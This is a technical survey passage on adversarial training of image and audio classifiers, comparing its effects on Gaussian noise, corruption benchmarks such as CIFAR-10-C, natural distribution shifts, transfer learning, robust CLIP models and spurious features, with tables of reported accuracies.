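Better accuracy in noise increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, increases the distance from 0.23 to 0.31. To reach 0.5, the classifier would have to fail on only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million, and a normal test would show no errors long before the rate fell that low.

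Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of noisy copies wrong, then used projected gradient ascent to look for the nearest error. Most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the distance to the nearest error and the noise level the network could tolerate. Adversarial training increased the distance more, while training on noisy images gave the larger gain in noise tolerance.

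We can drop the assumption of a flat boundary if we measure distance from the noisy images instead of the clean one. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a network gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary keeps errors as far away as this bound allows. It follows that a network whose errors are more than 0.5 away from most noisy copies at σ = 0.1 must get fewer than one in 3.5 million of them wrong. Worst-case robustness therefore implies average-case robustness here, but only for Gaussian noise. The network must also be robust around noisy images, whereas adversarial training usually starts from clean ones.

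This gap matters for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was 78.2% accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network. It had apparently learned to threshold each pixel to black or white, which cancels any change inside its ℓ∞ ball but offers little protection against larger ones. No such shortcut appeared on CIFAR-10.

Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that had merely hidden the gradient from attackers. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Researchers can therefore check a claimed defence by testing it in noise, which takes little compute. However, the MNIST network would have failed this check even though it was robust inside its norm ball.

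### Gains on fine detail, losses in fog

Ford and colleagues found that average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 76.3% with ordinary training, 80.9% with adversarial training at ε = 8/255, and 81.2% with training on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1. But both alternatives did much worse than ordinary training on some corruptions. Under the most severe contrast change, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% for the adversarially trained one and 19.4% for the one trained on noise. In the thickest fog, the figures were 76.6%, 44.2% and 38.0%. Under the mildest contrast change, the adversarially trained network trailed the ordinary one by only eight points, about the same as on clean images, and the gap widened as the change became more severe.

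Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, looked for an explanation in the frequencies that each corruption changes. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves are broad gradations of light and dark, and high-frequency waves are fine stripes that supply edges and texture. To measure a corruption's frequencies, Yin and colleagues subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one, transformed the difference, and averaged the strength of each frequency over many images. Fog and contrast mostly change the low frequencies, where natural images also have most of their content. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, and most blurs remove fine detail, so both count as relatively high-frequency.

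They then tested networks on one frequency at a time by adding a single wave of ℓ2 length 4 to each colour channel of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recording the error rate. They repeated this for every wave to map how the error rate varied with frequency. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network and the one trained on noise did far better at high frequencies but somewhat worse at the very lowest. In a separate test with random noise in a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of either of the other two.

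Fine detail helps ordinary networks classify images. Yin and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet photographs filtered to keep only high frequencies. The pictures look nearly blank to a person, but the networks still reached 50% accuracy. Adversarial training discourages the use of this detail because small perturbations can easily change it. The network then relies more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb.

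The table gives Yin and colleagues' accuracies on CIFAR-10-C in per cent, each averaged over the five severities. Their 15 corruptions include speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of Gaussian noise and frost. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that another group tuned for clean accuracy. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test also includes them.

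| | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 89.8 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 87.1 | 96.4 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of all 15 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 86.1 |
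| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

Adversarial training did better than ordinary training on eight of the 15 corruptions and worse on seven. How much worse it did on contrast is uncertain. Ford and colleagues also report 77.0% for the adversarially trained network, but 92.2% for their ordinary network, a gap of 15 points compared with five in the other paper. The two papers' results for fog are close.

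Whether adversarial training helped overall depends on the score. Mean corruption error, in the last row, compares a model f with a baseline f₀, here the ordinary network. If E with subscripts k and s is the error rate under corruption k at severity s, then

$$\text{mCE}(f)=100\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f)}{\sum_{s}E_{k,s}(f_0)}$$

Adversarial training raised average accuracy by nearly four points but made this score 8% worse, because each corruption enters the score as a ratio of error rates. On glass blur, adversarial training cut the error rate from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. On brightness, it raised the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. So an eight-point loss on an easy corruption outweighs a 23-point gain on a hard one. For a user who expects each corruption equally often and cares about the number of mistakes, average accuracy is the better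 measure.

One of their comparisons suggests that the benefit has little to do with training on worst cases. A network trained without an adversary, but with a filter in front of it that removes high frequencies, averaged 83.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, with a mean corruption error of 89. Both scores were better than with adversarial training, and clean accuracy was 92.4% instead of 87.3%. The filtered network was also worse than the ordinary one on fog and contrast, as the frequency account predicts. However, it did worse than the adversarially trained network on noise, so adversarial training does more than remove high frequencies.

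The frequency account also has an important failure. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. This should have made the network more robust to fog if weakness at low frequencies were the whole problem, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, even though it became more robust to single low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss, but not low ones, because most of the image is in the low frequencies. The noise also doesn't reproduce the way the waves combine in actual fog. The pattern may also vary between networks. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset and architecture as well as its training method.

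AutoAugment, the most accurate method in the table, did not reduce clean accuracy and beat ordinary training on every corruption except pixelation. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all but one of the corruptions and tested them on the one left out, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had recommended. These networks did better than the adversarially trained network on all 13 corruptions that they could test this way. The comparison favours augmentation, because a network trained on shot noise is well prepared for speckle noise. Even so, the network trained without fog had 90.6% accuracy on it, against 72.6% for the adversarially trained network.

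### A much smaller ε

By 2020, published results conflicted on whether adversarial training helped with corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reported that ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training could strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, most of all under fog and contrast, and noted that this contradicted the CIFAR-10 result of Ford and colleagues. Kireev and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had used existing robust networks, with ε chosen for adversarial attacks and never adjusted for corruptions.

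Kireev and colleagues then trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with a range of values of ε. Ordinary training gave about 74.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training with the usual ε = 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly worse. With ε = 1/255, which lets the adversary change each pixel value by at most one level out of 255, it gave 82.7%. They attribute the difference to the loss of accuracy on clean images. A network that makes more mistakes on clean images tends to make more on corrupted ones too, and at ε = 8/255 this loss cancels the gain from adversarial training.

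They then searched for the best settings for each method on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. AugMix augments a picture by blending several simple transformations of it. The version below also penalises a network for giving different answers to different blends. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
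|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix with penalty | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with penalty, plus layerwise adversary | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

Adversarial training raises accuracy on corrupted images by nearly nine points on CIFAR-10 but by less than one on the larger photographs. Augmentation raises it by about 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on the larger photographs. The settings came from a search on the test corruptions, which would normally inflate every method's accuracy, but Kireev and colleagues report that a search on separate validation corruptions led to the same results.

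The noise row needs a caveat because Gaussian noise is also one of the test corruptions. The result also depends on how noise is added during training. Noise with a fixed σ nearly always has a length close to σ√n, so a network trained only on noisy images learns about a thin shell around each photograph and not the space inside it. Kireev and colleagues trained one network entirely on images with σ = 0.05 and found that its loss was lowest near that noise level and higher with less noise. When they doubled σ and left half the images clean, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training, which allows perturbations anywhere inside the ball, didn't show this problem.

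The best ℓ2 training radius on CIFAR-10 was only 0.1, less than a quarter of the average distance between clean images and images with the mildest corruption in the set. Robustness to attacks doesn't usually extend far past the training radius, but the benefit for corruptions did. ℓ2 adversarial training improved average accuracy in each category of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital). Fog and contrast were exceptions, and every simpler method in the comparison lost accuracy on both.

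Adversarial training may also improve calibration, which is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. On CIFAR-10-C, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16.6% for ordinary training, 10.5% for ℓ2 adversarial training and 6.5% for AugMix with the penalty. On ImageNet-100, however, ℓ∞ adversarial training widened the gap from 10.0% to 12.4%.

The last row of the table is the best evidence in favour of adversarial training. Its adversary alters the values inside several layers of the network as well as the pixels, which roughly imitates a limit on how different two images look. Adding this training to AugMix raised accuracy on corrupted images by one point on CIFAR-10 and by nearly two on ImageNet-100, so it apparently helps in a way that augmentation alone does not. On ImageNet-100, however, it also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. With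 these numbers, it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 42% of images are corrupted.

### Newer forms of adversarial training

Recent methods are designed to avoid losing clean accuracy. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train up to three copies of a network side by side, one on clean images, one against ℓ∞ attacks and one against ℓ2 attacks. They keep a running average of the copies' parameters and periodically reset every copy to that average. The final network is the average, so it is no larger than a normal one.

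With ResNet-18, the three-copy version scored 77.8% on CIFAR-10-C and plain adversarial training scored 75.2%. With a larger network, the scores were 79.6% and 74.8%. The comparison includes neither ordinary training nor augmentation, so it can't show that any of these methods beats either. The nearest baselines for the same architecture come from Kireev and colleagues, who report 74.6% for ordinary training and 88.6% for AugMix with the penalty. Those baselines cover all severities, whereas Wang and colleagues label their figures as the highest severity only, which would be a harder test. But the label may be wrong, because their 75.2% for plain adversarial training is so close to the 73.8% that Kireev and colleagues found over all severities. If it is wrong, simply reducing ε to 1/255 gained more than the new method did.

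The same experiments give little support to the idea that networks more robust to attacks are also more robust to corruptions. The ResNet-18 with the highest accuracy under strong ℓ∞ attack (48.3%) scored only 53.9% on CIFAR-10-C. The three-copy network scored highest on CIFAR-10-C but was slightly less accurate under attack than plain adversarial training (43.2% against 44.4%). Some of the low scores look suspicious. On a related test of gradually changing images, one method scored 48.0% with the small network and 85.8% with the large one, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. If we leave out the methods with such scores, the differences on CIFAR-10-C are only a few points, and most of the networks that did better than plain adversarial training were also more accurate on clean images.

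## Do adversarially trained models do better on data collected elsewhere?

A program that adds fog to a photograph produces a synthetic shift, because it edits an existing image. A natural shift comes from collecting unedited data in a different way, for instance at another hospital or with another kind of microphone. Researchers can measure the effect of a natural shift by testing models on a second set of data collected this way. However, a training method can seem to improve robustness when it has only made the model a better classifier in general.

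### Effective and relative robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two models. Model A labels 80% of ordinary test images correctly and 75% of shifted ones, a drop of 5 points. Model B labels 90% and 76% correctly, a drop of 14 points. Judged by shifted accuracy alone, model B would seem more robust, but its one-point lead may come entirely from its higher accuracy on ordinary images.

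To separate the two, Taori and colleagues work out what shifted accuracy to expect from a given ordinary accuracy. They plot both accuracies for many ordinarily trained models and fit a straight line. They first stretch the axes with the logit function, which makes a step from 98% to 99% count for more than a step from 50% to 51%:

$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

Here x is ordinary accuracy, β(x) is the predicted shifted accuracy, and a and b are the fitted numbers. The effective robustness of a model f is its shifted accuracy beyond this prediction:

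$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinarily trained models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually score 70% on the shifted data, and those with 90% usually score 82%. Then ρ is +5 points for model A and −6 points for model B.

Relative robustness compares a model f′, trained with some intervention, with the same model f trained without it:

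$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f')-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

If adversarial training turns model B into model A, then τ is 75 − 76 = −1 point, even though ρ is +5 points.

Of these two finished models, model B is the better choice for use on the shifted data. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers, because a positive ρ means the method helped in a way that higher ordinary accuracy would not have. The method may therefore be worth combining with one that raises accuracy. Taori and colleagues count an intervention as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

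### 204 classifiers on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The trend lines come from 78 ordinarily trained models. Another 86 models used a method meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 were trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set.

The study covers seven natural shifts. Four are new collections of images. ImageNetV2 repeats the procedure that produced ImageNet's test set, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two further sets consist of single video frames. The fifth, ImageNet-A, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, misclassified. The last two compare neighbouring frames of the same video. People reviewed the labels for all seven, and people are about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, so an ideal classifier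 should lose very little accuracy.

On the four new collections, models' ordinary accuracy predicted their accuracy on the shifted data very well, with r² between 0.83 and 1.00. Robustness treatments mostly left models close to this trend line. Models that held up better under attack did not have higher effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (the correlation was −0.05) or ObjectNet (−0.26), and the correlation was weak on the two sets of video frames (0.30 and 0.36). Robustness to image corruptions was somewhat more strongly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24) and the video frames (0.61 and 0.52), but was uncorrelated with it on ObjectNet (−0.01).

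Some treatments helped on one shift, to single frames from YouTube videos. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had ρ = 5.4% and τ = 6.3% on these frames. This may be because YouTube compresses its videos, but Taori and colleagues don't explain the result. Two adversarially trained ResNet-50s each had ρ = 6.4% on the same frames, but most such models were no more accurate there than the ordinary network. Training on JPEG images did not consistently help on other natural shifts.

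Taori and colleagues tested existing adversarially trained networks. Training with a smaller ε might have worked better, as it did on CIFAR-10-C in tests by Kireev and colleagues. But a smaller ε barely helped in their tests on larger photographs, so there is no strong reason to expect it to change the result on ImageNet.

ImageNet-A scores follow an unusual pattern because the images were filtered using a ResNet-50, a network from 2015. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5%). Among more accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The set therefore largely measures how much better a model is than that ResNet-50. Robustness treatments hardly affected the scores.

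### The exception for neighbouring video frames

In the two tests with neighbouring frames, the ordinary score is accuracy on one frame from each clip. The shifted score is accuracy on whichever of the surrounding 20 frames the model handles worst. The frames look much alike to a person, so the shifted score is close to accuracy under an adversarial attack limited to changes that really occurred.

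Adversarially trained models had clear effective robustness here, with an average ρ of 6.7% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9% on YTBB-Robust, the set made from YouTube clips. But their average τ, calculated for the models based on a ResNet-50, was −8.5% and −0.7%. So an adversarially trained network loses less accuracy than a standard one between an ordinary frame and the worst one nearby, but its accuracy on ordinary frames is so much lower that it is still wrong more often on the worst frame.

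For the ResNet-50 models alone, ρ averaged 4.3 percentage points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 3.9 on the YouTube clips. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the trend line, then τ equals ρ plus the change in predicted accuracy. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust this gives −8.5 = 4.3 − 12.8, so the fall in ordinary accuracy alone would have lowered accuracy on these videos by 12.8 points, and the added robustness recovered about a third of that. On the YouTube clips, the fall in ordinary accuracy would have lowered accuracy by 4.6 points, and the added robustness recovered 3.9 of them.

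A user who wants correct labels is therefore better off, on average, with the ordinary network, even if only the worst frame in each clip matters. The adversarially trained network could still suit someone who needs accuracy in use to stay close to the accuracy measured beforehand. If it could be trained without losing ordinary accuracy, the positive ρ suggests that it would be more accurate than the ordinary network on these clips. One model in the study had both high accuracy and substantial effective robustness on these clips (ρ = 2.4% and 7.4%), but it achieved this through self-training, in which a network learns from its own labels for a huge collection of extra images.

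### Paintings, sculptures and more data

Adversarial training did much better on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes that Taori and colleagues analysed separately. One adversarially trained network had ρ = 22.7% and τ = 5.7%, so it made fewer mistakes than its ordinary counterpart. AdvProp, a method that trains on clean and adversarial images together, had ρ = 7.5% and the highest accuracy of any model without extra data, at 57.8%. This fits the finding that adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail. A painted dog keeps the outline of a dog but loses the texture of fur, so a network that depends on texture is at a disadvantage.

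More training data was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several of the natural shifts, and the gains were small and unreliable. On the new image collections, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had ρ = 2.1%, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had ρ = 1.5%. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the fall in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had ρ = −0.23%. On ImageNet-R, extra data raised ρ by as much as 29.1%, but not for every model.

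To find out what about the data mattered, Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of ImageNet's images, and others on 500, 250 or 125 of its 1,000 classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. More images of the same kind therefore don't seem to be enough to improve effective robustness. The larger collections may help because they contain different kinds of images, or because the effect appears only in datasets larger than ImageNet, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

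### Bird recordings

The clearest gain from adversarial training under a natural shift comes from audio classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings from Xeno-Canto, a public archive of user-uploaded recordings that mostly feature a single bird. They tested the networks on seven datasets from different places, recorded by fixed field sensors that pick up wind, insects and several species calling at once. For each test set, they trained networks only on the species that occur in it, so unfamiliar species can't explain the errors.

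The networks classify a spectrogram, a picture that shows how loud each pitch is at each moment. Heinrich and colleagues used two designs with the same main body. ConvNeXt is a standard image network, and AudioProtoPNet compares parts of the spectrogram with learned examples of typical sounds. Each baseline was the same network with the same data augmentation, loss and optimiser settings, but without the adversarial components.

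The adversarial version keeps the usual loss on clean recordings and adds a penalty, of the kind used in TRADES, for changes in the network's output when an adversary alters the spectrogram. The adversary takes one gradient step and can change each spectrogram value by at most ε = 0.1 (an ℓ∞ bound). During training, a second adversary perturbs the network's weights in the direction that most increases the loss, which favours solutions that don't depend on exact weight values.

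Heinrich and colleagues scored the networks by class mean average precision, which measures how reliably a network gives higher confidence to recordings that contain a species than to those that don't, averaged over species. A perfect score is 1. AudioProtoPNet's average over the seven test sets rose from 0.38 to 0.42, a relative gain of 10.5%, and ConvNeXt's rose from 0.38 to 0.41. AudioProtoPNet improved most on two sets where the baseline was weak, from 0.25 to 0.32 and from 0.37 to 0.44. It didn't improve on the set with the highest baseline, 0.68. ConvNeXt lost 0.01 on one set.

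On average, τ is positive, which is what a user wants. The comparison doesn't give ρ, because calculating ρ requires scores on held-out recordings of the same kind as the training data and a trend line for ordinary models.

The type of shift may partly explain why adversarial training helped here but not on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. A different microphone or steady background noise changes many spectrogram values by modest amounts, which resembles the perturbations in training more than a new viewpoint or a new kind of scene does. Heinrich and colleagues also estimated the size of the shift for each test set and found that larger shifts tended to go with larger gains. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the training method described above and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal representation. This is weak evidence, because with only seven test sets a rank correlation has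 to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level.

Another possibility is that the training worked as a regulariser, stopping the networks from fitting the archive recordings too closely. The results under attack suggest this, because the networks that did better in the field were still not very robust. Under an attack on the output with ε = 0.05, half the limit used in training, every network kept less than 1% of its performance. Even at ε = 0.01, AudioProtoPNet kept only 15% after adversarial training, compared with 3% after ordinary training. Perturbing the weights may therefore have helped as much as perturbing the recordings, but Heinrich and colleagues don't test the two separately.

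Choosing ε on field recordings from an eighth location gave the adversarial method some information about the shift. This probably matters little, because AudioProtoPNet scored 0.59 there for every ε from 0.05 to 0.2, compared with 0.49 for the baseline.

### Unseen domains and an unseen hospital

Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, ran a similar experiment on images, with the opposite result. They trained networks on several domains at once and tested them on one left out of training. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, so a network is trained on three of these and tested on the fourth. The networks started from an ordinary ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Adversarial training gave equal weight to clean images and to images altered by at most 2/255 in ℓ∞.

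The table shows percentage accuracy on unaltered images. The last row is CAMELYON17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and then from a fifth.

| Dataset | Training domains, ordinary | Training domains, adversarial | Unseen domain, ordinary | Unseen domain, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 94.7 | 92.8 | 80.2 | 75.3 |
| OfficeHome | 77.1 | 72.0 | 58.9 | 52.2 |
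| VLCS | 84.3 | 79.7 | 74.6 | 69.2 |
| TerraIncognita | 86.7 | 71.6 | 44.1 | 27.5 |
| CAMELYON17 | 97.5 | 95.3 | 93.6 | 91.4 |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy in every unseen domain. In the first four datasets, it lowered accuracy more in the unseen domains than in the training domains. On PACS, for instance, accuracy fell by two points in the training domains and five in the unseen one. The drop from training to unseen domains was therefore larger with adversarial training, whereas on video frames it was smaller. On the hospital data, accuracy fell by only about two points in both the training and unseen hospitals, and accuracy in the unseen hospital varied by about that much between training runs. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that the difference between hospitals may resemble pixel perturbations, which is similar to the explanation above for bird recordings.

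Alhamoud and colleagues also tried TRADES, which keeps the clean loss and penalises changes in output. In most cases it did worse on unseen domains than the simpler mixture of clean and altered images. So the form of the penalty isn't enough to explain the better results with bird sounds, which leaves the weight perturbation and the nature of the data as possible explanations.

The PACS results also show that the gain on ImageNet-R doesn't extend to every change of artistic style. This may be because the PACS networks had already trained on three styles, so even the ordinary ones were less likely to depend on the texture of photographs.

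### When labelled data from the new source are available

Adversarial training looks much better if the user can train further on the new data. This is called transfer learning, where a network trained on one large dataset is the starting point for another task. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) took ImageNet classifiers, some ordinary and some adversarially trained in ℓ2, and adapted them to 12 other image datasets.

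They did this in two ways. With fixed features, the network stays unchanged and only a linear classifier on top of its last internal layer learns the new task. In this setting, the adversarially trained networks had higher average accuracy on all 12 datasets, though on some the lead was negligible. Accuracy rose from 81.3% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.1% to 81.2% on CIFAR-100. The average gain on the other ten datasets was 2.7 percentage points.

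In full-network transfer, every weight keeps training on the new task. This usually gives better results, and here it shrank the advantage of adversarial training to about 0.8 points on average. Within statistical error, adversarially trained networks matched or beat ordinary ones on all 12 datasets. They were also better starting points for systems that locate objects in pictures.

The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for most of the other tasks. Salman and colleagues think the best ε depends on how much fine detail the task requires. They imagine a dataset in which one pixel, with a value of either 0 or δ, determines the class. An ordinary network can use that pixel however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore all changes up to ε cannot use it if δ is smaller than ε. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so they contain no fine detail even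 after being enlarged to ImageNet's size. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in all 12 datasets to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with ε in much the same way on each.

In Salman and colleagues' experiments, one architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet with ordinary training and 56.8% with adversarial training at ε = 3, but after full-network transfer to CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained version scored 97.3% and the ordinarily trained one 96.1%. Among networks trained with the same ε, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. They conclude that robustness and accuracy each help transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness but reduces accuracy.

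This is consistent with the losses on unseen domains. Further training on labelled examples lets a network relearn how its features relate to the classes and recover some of the accuracy it lost through adversarial training, but a user whose data change without warning has no such examples.

### Vision-language models

Most of these experiments used networks trained on ImageNet or smaller sets. Many current systems start from models such as CLIP, which was trained on a vast number of images paired with text from the web. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by choosing the best match among phrases like "a photo of a dog". Other researchers have made robust versions of CLIP by continuing its training on adversarial images.

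Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, compared 22 vision-language models, including three of OpenAI's CLIP models and six robust ones. The robust versions had accuracy comparable to standard CLIP's on ImageNet but scored lower on ImageNet-A, at 34.2%, and on photographs of objects with a misleading written word attached, at 31.6%. Jia and colleagues report that robust CLIP did worse than standard CLIP in most cases across classification, outlining objects and answering questions about pictures.

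This is a reason not to assume that robust pretrained models are safer in general, but it is weak evidence about natural shifts. ImageNet-A has the selection problem described above. The misleading words are closer to a deliberate attack than to a change in data collection, and a third test used images generated to cause errors. The groups of models being compared may also differ in other ways. SigLIP2, a newer family trained on images and text without adversarial training, did best overall. Jia and colleagues suggest that more varied training data may explain this, which would agree with the ImageNet results, but SigLIP2 also has a different training loss.

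### Does robustness itself survive a shift?

For a user who does face attackers, the robust accuracy measured in the laboratory may not hold on data from elsewhere. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 adversarially robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, taking 187 from published work and training the rest themselves. They attacked each model with the same kind of attack it had been trained against, using images from natural shifts and images with the 15 common corruptions. Their average gave equal weight to the natural shifts and the corruptions.

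On shifted data, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Part of the drop occurs because the models misclassify more of the shifted images even without an attack. The CIFAR-10 model that was most robust on ordinary data fell from 93.2% to 76.0% in clean accuracy and from 70.7% to 44.4% in robust accuracy. It also became less robust on the images it classified correctly, of which 76% withstood the attack on ordinary data but only 58% did on shifted data.

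Averages can hide severe failures. When Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the images, models lost 9 points of robust accuracy on average, but one published method lost 46.

For most shifts, robust accuracy on ordinary data predicted robust accuracy on shifted data well, with r² above 0.9. The link was weaker for noise, fog, contrast, ImageNet-A and renditions such as paintings. Extending the fitted lines, Li and colleagues predict that a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary data would reach only 66%, 71% and 43% on shifted data in the three groups. They conclude that existing methods are unlikely to achieve high robustness under shift.

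These ceilings depend heavily on how Li and colleagues fitted the line. They used raw percentages, so the line can predict any level of robustness on shifted data when ordinary robustness reaches 100%. On the logit axes that Taori and colleagues used, any rising line reaches 100% on shifted data when it reaches 100% on ordinary data, so there would be no ceiling. No model is near 100%, so we can't tell from the data which line is right. The slopes among existing models are more trustworthy, and some are discouraging. For fog on ImageNet, ten more points of ordinary robust accuracy are associated with only about one more point in fog.

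Training with extra data raised robust accuracy on shifted images by more than its effect on ordinary robust accuracy would predict, and artificially generated images worked about as well as real ones. Changing from a ResNet to a newer architecture also helped. Most data augmentation methods raised robust accuracy on shifted images too, but by less than predicted.

Alhamoud and colleagues found that robustness carried over to some unseen domains much better than to others. With the simpler form of adversarial training, robust accuracy under a strong attack fell from 76.0% to 56.7% on PACS and from 83.3% to 61.0% in the unseen hospital. Ordinary networks had almost no robust accuracy in either place. On TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, robust accuracy fell from 52.9% to 4.0% at new camera locations. Their description of robustness as generalising to unseen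 domains therefore does not fit this dataset.

They also measured certificates based on randomised inputs. On PACS, the average distance within which a ResNet-50's prediction was provably stable shrank by only about 6% in unseen domains. Visual similarity between domains did not predict these results. Photographs were farthest from the other three domains by a standard measure of image similarity, yet certificates against some changes, such as sideways shifts, covered a larger range on photographs than in the training domains.

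For users who don't face attackers, the most relevant comparison in OODRobustBench is between the most adversarially robust model and two networks designed to handle image corruptions. On shifted CIFAR-10 data, the two networks had clean accuracies of 83.5% and 80.3%, compared with 76.0% for the most robust model. Corruptions make up half of that score, which favours the two networks. One of them, by Kireev and colleagues, was trained adversarially, but with small perturbations. Under the benchmark's standard attack, both had a robust accuracy of 1% or less, even on ordinary images.

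## When does adversarial training make a model rely on the wrong cues?

A spurious feature is a property that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Using one raises a network's accuracy until the data change and the correlation no longer holds. The Wasserstein guarantees give little protection against such a change.

The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of places, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. An ordinarily trained ResNet-50 had 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on its worst group.

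That network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions, so it had probably memorised them. A much stronger penalty on large weights makes memorising harder. It lowered accuracy in the worst group to 21.3%, while average accuracy stayed at 95.7%. So restraining a network can make it depend more on a spurious feature, if that feature predicts the label often enough.

### Fragile true cues and sturdy spurious ones

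Adversarial training penalises a network for using any cue that a small perturbation can reverse, whether or not the cue is a true one. A bird's bill may occupy only a few pixels, so a small perturbation can disguise its shape, whereas turning a lake in the background into a forest means changing most of the picture. A network trained to classify birds despite such perturbations may therefore do better by relying less on the bill and more on the lake.

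Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, tested this idea by adding a sturdy spurious cue to CIFAR-10. They made most images from five of the classes redder and most from the other five greener, raising one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the usual ℓ∞ attack limit of 8/255. They trained networks in the ordinary way and attacked them on test images with the same colour pattern. The networks were more accurate under attack when the colour cue was more reliable, and this gain was up to four times the gain on clean images.

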